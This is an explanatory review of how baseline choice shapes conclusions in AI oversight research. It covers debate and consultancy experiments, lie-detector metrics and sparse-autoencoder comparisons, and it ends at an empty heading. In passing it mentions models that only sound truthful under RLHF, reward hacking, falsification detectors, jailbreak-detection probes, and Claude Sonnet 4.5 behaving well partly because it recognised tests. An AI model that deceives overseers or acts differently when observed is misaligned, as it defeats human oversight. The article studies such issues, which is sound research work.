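# Baselines in AI safety experiments: how the comparison chosen shapes the conclusion

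## What a baseline does in an oversight experiment

In AI safety experiments, a baseline is the condition that researchers compare a proposed method with. For example, a team testing a new way of supervising a language model measures how well a supervisor does with the method and how well the same supervisor does under the baseline, then reports the difference as the gain. The baseline may be a supervisor who gets no help, one who hears a single adviser, or one who accepts whatever the stronger model answers. Because the gain is a difference, its size, and sometimes its sign, depends on the baseline as much as on the method.

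Most of the methods discussed here belong to a field called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for reliable supervision that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Developers need such supervision because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training will produce models that sound truthful without necessarily being so, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

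Model outputs that are hard for people to check are already common. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give the examples of a graduate-level physics solution, which only someone with the right expertise can confirm, and a literature review, which takes a long time to check. People also tend to accept what a model suggests. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the model's wrong suggestions 61% of the time on the items that most needed human judgment.

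### The standard set-up

Researchers can't grade supervision on questions that nobody can answer, so they choose questions that are hard only for the supervisor. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into a research programme. The experimenters choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated and debunked material. A sandwiching experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get only appropriate advice out of it without consulting a doctor or a medical journal.

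As a shortcut, Bowman and colleagues also allowed experimenters to replace the experts with an answer key, and later debate experiments have done the same. A stronger model works on a question, usually one with two candidate answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, gives a verdict. An oversight protocol sets who speaks, for which answer, for how many rounds, and whether the judge may ask questions. Afterwards, the experimenters compare the verdicts with the key.

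In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use the answer key only for measurement, except in one reference run that trains on it. They keep it out of the other training runs because a developer who had such answers would train on them directly and would not need a judge. They use competition-style mathematics problems, with a small Gemini model judging a larger one. This pairing mimics a future they expect, in which a previous generation of model oversees the training of the next.

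An oversight experiment needs a judge who is weaker than the model. One way to arrange this is information asymmetry, in which the model sees material that the judge does not. Michael and colleagues asked human judges reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories but withheld the stories. The debaters had the full text and could reveal short verified quotations, on average at most 1.8% of a story per round. Because the stories were fiction, the judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew.

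Other experiments hide nothing from the judge and rely on a gap in ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge on which both sides see the same material, on the grounds that superhuman systems will differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to documents. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows the judge a programming problem or a grid puzzle together with the proposed solution, so the judge has to check an answer rather than recover a missing passage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human non-experts judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image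 molecules.

### Debate

The central protocol in this work is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

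"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind. If both agents play well, the judge only has to follow this single line of attack and reply, rather than survey every argument about every destination. In the paper's second example, a novice at the board game Go cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, but can let two copies of the program play the game out and then count the score.

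The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The experiments exist because Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

Experimenters have since changed the rules of debate. In the reading-comprehension studies, two debaters usually defend opposite answers that the experimenters assigned to them. Elasky and colleagues have one model propose a solution and a critic that may agree or disagree with it. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues also use a proposer and a critic, but the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the proposer fails to win, so the critic gains from every successful objection. Most other studies prompt existing models to debate and never train them on the outcome. This only approximates the original idea because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge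 in their 2024 study, the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged.

### Scores and error rates

The most common score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer key. Many judges also state a probability for each answer, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. Arnesen and colleagues convert these probabilities to accuracy by counting the judge as correct whenever it gives the right answer more than 50%. Averaging the probabilities given to the right answer keeps more detail, because the average rises when a judge moves from 55% to 95%, while accuracy stays the same. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, prefer to score the protocol by how much better a model does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

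Studies of monitors and lie detectors need other measures. A detector typically scores each output for how suspicious it looks, and someone must choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real cases that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that do.

Suppose a detector scores nine answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Four are lies, with scores of 90, 80, 60 and 30, and five are honest, with scores of 70, 40, 20, 15 and 10. A threshold of 50 catches three of the four lies and flags one of the five honest answers, for a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 75 removes the false positive but misses another lie, so the detection rate drops to 50%. Lowering it to 25 catches every lie but flags two honest answers.

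AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, as explained in a review of medical testing, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024). The nine answers make 20 pairs of one lie and one honest answer. The lie scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

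A detector with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at the threshold an operator would choose. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on a classifier, trained on a model's internal activations, whose AUROC for spotting falsification was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Operators may well want a rate as low as 1%, since even that would mean 100 false alarms a day for a system that produces 10,000 honest answers a day.

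"False positive" has a slightly different meaning in debate experiments. Elasky and colleagues use it for cases where a judge endorses a wrong answer. They consider this the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

### The baselines in use

Any of these scores becomes a gain only when the experimenters subtract the score of something else. The candidates are these.

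- The naive judge answers with no help from the stronger model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, pair it with an expert judge, who has the full text and marks the upper end of the scale.
- In random consultancy, one model argues to the judge for an answer assigned to it at random, so it defends the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this condition under the plain name of consultancy.
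- In open consultancy, the model chooses an answer itself and argues for that.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads two independent one-sided cases whose authors never see or answer each other.
- Deference means accepting the stronger model's answer unchecked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hold that experimenters should test whether a protocol beats it.
- A trusted monitor is a weaker model, believed not to be working against its operators, that reads a stronger model's output and flags problems.
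- For lie detection there is the option of just asking the model whether it lied. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares a detector built on that question with three others.

Researchers with scores for both a lower and an upper reference point sometimes report the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between the two scores that the method closes. This figure depends on the lower reference point, just as a plain gain over that point does.

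Some baselines isolate one ingredient of a method. Double consultancy, for instance, gives the judge both sides of the case but no rebuttals. Other baselines are closer to what people already do with AI systems. A user typically reviews a single model's answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that this interaction has the structure of consultancy. A baseline is a strawman if it is too weak to support the claim someone draws from beating it.

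### An invented example

In an invented example, a judge answers many two-choice questions, and its score is the mean probability it puts on the correct answer. The judge scores 0.70 alone, 0.80 after an adviser argues for the correct answer, and 0.40 after an adviser argues for the wrong one. Compared with the judge alone, good advice raises the score by 0.10 and bad advice lowers it by 0.30.

Random consultancy mixes the two kinds of advice equally, so the judge scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60, which is worse than having no adviser. If the adviser instead chooses its own side and picks the right one 90% of the time, the judge scores 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76 under open consultancy. Under deference, the judge puts all its probability on the adviser's answer, so it scores 1 on 90% of questions and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.90.

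Finally, the same judge watches debates on the same questions and scores 0.75.

| Baseline | Judge's score under the baseline | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Random consultancy | 0.60 | +15 points |
| Judge alone | 0.70 | +5 points |
| Open consultancy | 0.76 | −1 point |
| Deference | 0.90 | −15 points |

The debates are identical in all four rows. A researcher who ran only the first comparison could truthfully report a large improvement, while one who ran only the last could truthfully report that debate made the results worse.

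The comparison depends heavily on the adviser's reliability. If the adviser picks the right side in a fraction *q* of cases, the judge's score is 0.40 + 0.40*q*. In random consultancy, *q* is 0.5. Consultancy becomes better than having no adviser once *q* passes 0.75, and better than debate once *q* passes 0.875. So a more knowledgeable adviser could turn debate's gain over consultancy into a loss, even if the judge and the debates stayed the same.

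The calculation for open consultancy assumes that the judge is equally good at rejecting a wrong answer whether the consultant chose it or was assigned it, which is doubtful. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer, and suggested that a strong model goes wrong mostly on the harder questions. If the judge scored 0.30 instead of 0.40 when the consultant chose a wrong answer, open consultancy would score 0.75, the same as debate.

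Deference has the highest score in the table, even though the judge checks nothing. On the one question in ten where the adviser is wrong, the deferring judge assigns the right answer a probability of 0, while the judge in open consultancy still assigns it 0.40. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call deference OpenTrust. They argue that it would outscore any protocol when the judge is weak and the model is mostly truthful, even though it amounts to having no oversight.

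## What makes a baseline a strawman, and what makes it realistic

A diagnostic baseline matches a method in everything except one component, so that any difference in score comes from that component. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether rebuttals help a judge can compare debate with double consultancy, which leaves the rebuttals out. The baseline serves this purpose even if no one would ever supervise a model that way.

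A deployment baseline is the best available alternative a developer would use if the proposed method did not exist. It usually differs from the method in several ways. If debate beats deference, which means simply accepting the model's answer, researchers can't tell from that result whether the second debater, the rebuttals or the quotations helped the judge. But a developer deciding whether to pay for debates needs to know how they compare with deference.

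The two kinds of baseline support different claims. A component's effect is the method's score minus its score without that component, so measuring it takes a single comparison. Showing that developers should adopt the method requires outscoring every realistic alternative. In the invented example above, debate beat random consultancy and the judge alone but lost to deference, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to adopt it.

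The same distinction came up in the discussion under *Open consultancy*, a blog post proposing that advisers choose which side to argue. The post's author had assumed that debate papers were about how to use experts one can't trust, which calls for comparing debate with the best alternative. Some of the papers are instead about how to make debate work, and for those the author accepted random consultancy as a "debugging baseline".

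Whether a baseline is a strawman depends on the claim it is used to support. Random consultancy is a reasonable baseline for the claim that hearing a second, opposing adviser helps a judge who has no prior reason to trust either one, but it is a strawman for the claim that debate is the best way to get answers from an untrusted model.

### Three questions to ask

A reader can check a reported gain by asking three questions about the baseline.

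- Would anyone do this instead?
- Does the baseline lack information, computation or tuning that the method gets?
- Does the stated conclusion go further than beating the baseline allows?

A baseline that nobody would use in practice can still support a diagnostic claim, but not a practical one. Random consultancy is an example. A researcher who had used it in debate experiments, speaking only for himself, wrote in a comment on *Open consultancy* that he had not meant it as a way of answering real questions.

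The question about information, computation and tuning applies to both kinds of baseline. A diagnostic baseline should lack the component under study and nothing else. If debaters write six messages and a consultant writes one, the judge in the debate gets more text as well as an opposing view, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A deployment baseline should match what a competent developer would manage. A developer who relied on a single adviser would at least try a few prompts for it.

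One way to answer the last question is to identify the alternative implied by the main claim in the paper's abstract. For example, a claim that a method "improves oversight" suggests that it improves on the oversight developers have now, even if the experiment used a different baseline.

A baseline that nobody would use in practice can still be a very good diagnostic baseline. Suppose a company tests a new blood-pressure drug against a placebo, although doctors already prescribe an effective drug. No doctor would give a patient the placebo instead, but the placebo group has the same appointments and expectations as the treated group and lacks only the active ingredient. The comparison can therefore show that the new drug lowers blood pressure, but the placebo is a strawman if the company concludes that doctors should switch to the new drug.

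Replacing the placebo with the existing drug doesn't fully solve the problem. If patients on the two drugs do equally well, perhaps both drugs worked, or perhaps neither did because the patients skipped doses or would have improved anyway. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running a trial with all three groups. The ethical objection is that trials are supposed to start from equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which group will do better, and everyone expects a placebo to do worse than a drug known to work. Experiments on AI oversight rarely face this objection, since a bad adviser in a reading-comprehension test doesn't harm the judge. Researchers can usually run a diagnostic and a deployment baseline side by side, and the main obstacle is cost.

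A strawman baseline is a concern only when the method beats it. A drug that beats a placebo may still be useless in practice, but failing to beat one is strong evidence against the drug.

### How often weak baselines inflate results

Two groups of researchers have counted weak baselines in other areas of machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the advantage a neural network could offer is speed. The review covered papers available by April 2023 and found 82 that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 reported that the neural network did better, and 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

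McGreivy and Hakim called a baseline weak if it broke either of two rules. The first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds at high accuracy and 1 second at low accuracy, while a neural network takes 2 seconds at the same low accuracy. Comparing the network's 2 seconds with the solver's 100 makes the network look 50 times faster, but at equal accuracy it is half as fast. The second is to compare with an efficient numerical method, since a poorly chosen algorithm can be slower by orders of magnitude.

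They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the neural network. One reported speed-up of 24 times became a slowdown of 10 times. In another case, the gain shrank from about 1,000 times to 7. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple geometries, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the whole field. Judging whether a numerical method is efficient also takes expertise, and two researchers made that judgment here. But many of the comparisons failed because they tested the methods at unequal accuracy, which is easier to check.

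Recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have had a similar problem. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural recommenders. Only seven were reproducible. Simple methods, once tuned, often outperformed six of the seven, and the remaining one didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. On one dataset, a neural method put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. The original paper hadn't tried that baseline. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural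 ones.

Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. If a neural method gets published after beating a badly tuned competitor, researchers may compare the next neural method only with the published one, and a long series of improvements can leave the field no better than a simple method from years before. Selective reporting adds to the problem. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a type of neural solver widely known to be slower than standard methods, and found that only 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract. Of the 76 papers reporting an advantage, 61 mentioned relative speed in the abstract.

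These studies cover research practice up to 2018 and early 2023, in fields with a standard method that researchers could measure. Oversight research often has no standard method to compare against, so the same percentages may not apply. The mechanisms could easily be the same, though, because researchers in any field put more work into their own method than into the baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

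In safety research, simple baselines led one of the largest AI companies to change what its interpretability team worked on. The method compared with these baselines was the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a language model represents each word or piece of a word it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the list as a combination of features, each meant to stand for one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in one of its models. Anthropic manipulated this feature to make a chatbot that always brought up the bridge.

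The autoencoder's encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all the entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant *b*, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to label the features afterwards, typically by having a language model describe the texts that activate each one.

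Since nobody knows a model's true concepts, researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations. That accuracy doesn't show whether an autoencoder's features are useful. In 2025, several teams tested autoencoders on practical tasks that other methods could also do.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The usual tool for such tasks is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, and the alternative was a probe that takes a weighted sum of autoencoder features. To simulate a practitioner's choice, the team assembled a toolkit of five standard methods, picked the one that did best on validation data for each task, and measured its AUROC on separate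 test data. They then added the autoencoder probes to the toolkit and repeated the procedure. Comparing the two results shows how much the new method adds to the tools people already have, which is what a deployment baseline should measure.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected features to help when data were scarce or one class was rare, but found no meaningful improvement in those cases either. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes also did worse than logistic regression on mislabelled data, and often generalised worse to altered data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English prompts and 0.64 in their French translations.

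A later experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how a baseline with too little information can make a method look better than it is. When both probes read only the last token of each text, the autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of tasks. Its win rate rose to 19.6% when it could use features from the whole text while the ordinary probe still read only the last token. When the ordinary probe could use the whole text too, the autoencoder probe's win rate dropped to 8.7%. The team wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that early results repeatedly looked promising, but the gains disappeared when they searched hard for a strong baseline.

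*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering, which means making a model bring a given concept into its answers. The tests used 500 concepts for each setting and two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Steering with an autoencoder means turning up a feature, while steering with a prompt means adding an instruction to mention the concept.

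| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The autoencoder's detection score was low, at 0.695, largely because it relied on a machine-written description of each feature, while the other trained methods learned from labelled examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature, the gap to the linear probe shrank from 0.245 to 0.023. The autoencoder still trailed the probe, and it did only about as well as counting words, which doesn't look inside the model at all. In steering, better-chosen features didn't help, and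 prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder. Simple methods didn't always win, though, since the linear probe did worse than the autoencoder at steering.

### The decision and the defence

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested autoencoders on the safety task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected a probe using a few meaningful autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on new kinds of data. Probes using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and those using about 20 could but did distinctly worse than the linear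 probe on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team announced in 2025 that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own experiment would not have justified the change by itself. They also cited negative results on other tasks, the method's known flaws and how few convincing successes it had produced after so much investment. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where the method beats a baseline.

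By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was recommending that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and design new ones only after those fail. It cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it could tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations, computed from one pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders, a much more complex technique, did no better.

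The main defence of autoencoders is that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues point out that detection and steering both start from a concept the researcher has already named. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept and a prompt needs a description of it, so neither helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. Autoencoders produce lists of candidate concepts, which researchers have used to find out what predicts engagement with news headlines and what a model represents while it writes a poem. On this view, the negative results are sound but provide little evidence about discovery. Google DeepMind's team largely agrees, and still regards autoencoders as a powerful tool for finding unexpected things.

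Claims about discovery also need a baseline. Smith and colleagues noticed through an autoencoder feature that only their harmless prompts contained questions, a flaw that a probe could have exploited. They fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar flaws, including a dataset in which AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They then found that they could have reached the same conclusion by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Still, the autoencoder revealed the flaws first, and it can separate many patterns where a single probe finds one. The case for using autoencoders for discovery is therefore plausible, but it rests on fewer direct comparisons than the case against using them for detection.

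In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the steering result itself. They chose and labelled features using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering on several of the sites' topics came close to the score that *AxBench* reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, but still trailed prompting. The near-parity with LoRA is uncertain because they took its score from *AxBench* instead of measuring it on their own topics. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

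Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That complaint would be reasonable if the question were whether the features capture real concepts. But someone who wants a model to talk about baseball would prompt it anyway, and the advantage that instruction training gives prompting is a reason to use it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and used a baseline that nobody would deploy. They trained autoencoders in which one part, either the feature directions or the part that determines what activates each feature, was fixed at random values or held close to them. If the usual scores measure real learning, normal autoencoders should score much higher than this baseline. The normal autoencoders scored 0.90 against the baseline's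 0.87 for interpretability, and 0.72 against 0.69 for detecting concepts from a few features. For targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored slightly lower, at 0.72 against 0.73.

This baseline is deliberately weak, but it isn't a strawman, because normal autoencoders barely beat it. Their high interpretability scores are therefore poor evidence that they have found the model's own concepts, and someone using them for discovery would need to check the findings in another way. The result doesn't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing, though, because the baseline is less random than it sounds. In one version, each feature direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to the start, which leaves considerable room for learning.

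## The judge working alone and the judge with all the information

Researchers can assess an oversight protocol by comparing its score with those of a naive judge, who gets no help, and an expert judge, who sees everything the stronger model sees. "Expert" refers to information here, not skill, so an expert judge still makes mistakes. A protocol that scores below the naive judge has made the judge worse, and one that matches the expert judge works as well as showing the judge all the material.

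The naive judge is also a check on the test itself. Khan and colleagues used it to find out whether their judge models had seen the questions in training, since a model that answers well without the story may have memorized the answers.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined performance gap recovered for a different kind of experiment. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measured how far it outgrew its supervisor. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. Khan and colleagues adapted the formula to judges:

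performance gap recovered = (protocol's accuracy − naive judge's accuracy) / (expert judge's accuracy − naive judge's accuracy)

A value of 0 means the protocol did no better than the naive judge, and 1 means it matched the expert judge.

Suppose a judge scores 75% after debates and 90% with the full text. If the naive judge scores 70%, debate recovers 5 of 20 points, or 25%. If the naive judge scores 50%, debate recovers 25 of 40 points, or 62.5%. The judge makes just as many mistakes after the debates in both cases. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − (expert − protocol) / (expert − naive), so the percentage is higher when the naive judge scores lower, because the 15 points that debate fails to recover are a smaller share of the gap.

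The percentage can also make a small gain look large. In their 2026 study of debate as a training method, Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 72.6% when trained on a weak judge's verdicts with no critic, 74.7% when trained through debate, and 77.3% when trained on the answer key. The 45% is therefore a gain of 2.1 points across a gap of 4.7.

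Kenton and colleagues used the training run without a critic as their floor, a harder comparison that gave debate a lower score than the original definition would have. Under that definition, the floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and their judge could solve 66.7% of the problems alone. Measured from that floor, debate recovers 76% of the gap, and even training without a critic recovers 56%.

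### Debates about a hidden story

The best-known gain over a naive judge comes from an experiment Khan and colleagues published in early 2024. From QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, they took only questions about science-fiction stories that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half did after 45 seconds with the story. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

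The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, only they could read the story, and the experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations from it. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. To make the arguments more persuasive, the experimenters generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. The experiment used random consultancy.

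| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | 48% | 60% |
| Random consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Expert judge | 92.5% | 89% (from earlier research) |

For the model judge, debate recovered about 60% of the gap between the naive judge and the judge with all the information. The naive model scored 48%, about what guessing between two answers would give, so it evidently hadn't memorised the dataset. Debate's 28-point gain over the naive judge is therefore a gain over random guessing.

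The human figures are less reliable at both ends of the scale. The naive human judges answered a separate batch of 24 questions, while the main test used 47 others. Khan and colleagues didn't run a human expert condition, so they took the 89% from the dataset's creators. They expected it to be too low for their questions, which they had filtered for clear answers. Debate recovers 28 of 29 points (97%) if the ceiling is 89%, but 28 of 40 (70%) if careful readers would score 100%.

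### The weak-baseline problem

A judge in these debates reads passages from the story that the naive judge does not see, so the gain combines the effects of the evidence and the arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. They say it is clearest when experimenters hide a text but occurs more widely, because it is hard to adjust for how much information or intelligence each protocol gives the judge.

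Khan and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two effects. They let debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments apparently helped the debater with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. Model judges also did best after only one or two rounds of debate. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

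This suggests that much of the gain came from getting evidence to the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) interpreted the quotation test the same way, and doubted that people overseeing a superhuman system could verify quotations so conveniently.

Debate may still be a good way to find the evidence. Unlike a lone consultant, a debater has a reason to look for the passage an opponent would rather leave out. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. But a comparison with the naive judge can't show whether the contest between debaters mattered. A better control would be a judge who reads the same number of verified quotations as the debate judge, chosen by a search tool that isn't assigned a side.

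Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline according to what makes the judge weaker. If the judge lacks information, they would compare debate with a single consultant, who can also supply quotations. If the judge is a less capable model, they would compare debate with the best that model can do unaided, using worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

The naive judge is also an unrealistic baseline for deployment when the experiment hides a text from the judge. A developer who had the story would let the judge read it, and the model judge scored 92.5% with the story, compared with 76% through debate. The experiment is relevant to oversight only if the story stands for something a developer can't give the judge, such as knowledge a model absorbed in training. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't easily cite that kind of knowledge, so debaters might have nothing for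 the judge to verify.

### Nine tasks and four judges

When nothing is hidden from the judge, the naive judge has the same material as the judge of a debate, and the comparison is much fairer. Kenton and colleagues tested both this situation and the one where some information is hidden in 2024. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave the judge two possible answers to each question.

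Three of the nine tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY; a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation. Five hid nothing and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth combined text with images, which everyone could see.

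Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, although only the last could handle images. Debate beat random consultancy across all the tasks. The comparison with the naive judge was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against the naive judge, text hidden | Debate against the naive judge, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
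| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The difference between debate and the naive judge was not significant on the image questions either (p = 0.11). On questions about a text, every judge did best when it could read the text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a debate between two stronger models.

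Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the tasks with nothing hidden. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Of the two most informative judges, one showed a small gain and the other had a result that could easily be chance. Even the gain is weak evidence, because four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent effect 19% of the time if debate made no difference.

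Khan and colleagues had already reported signs of this in an appendix. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best unaided method on nine of ten benchmarks. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge didn't improve on its unaided score. The 28-point gain on stories hidden from the judge is therefore a poor guide to how debate affects a judge who can already see everything.

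If a judge who sees a debate beats the naive judge when no information is hidden from either, then it has learned something from the stronger model that it couldn't work out alone. That wouldn't show that debate was the reason, since a single explanation from the same model might have helped as much. Failing to beat the naive judge is a more serious result, because a developer could then drop the stronger model and save the cost of running it.

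A naive judge can also represent a training method that developers use. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare it to supervised learning, in which people give the answers they believe and a model is trained to match them. If a protocol can't beat this baseline, developers have no reason to give up the simpler method for it.

### Why the judges gained so little

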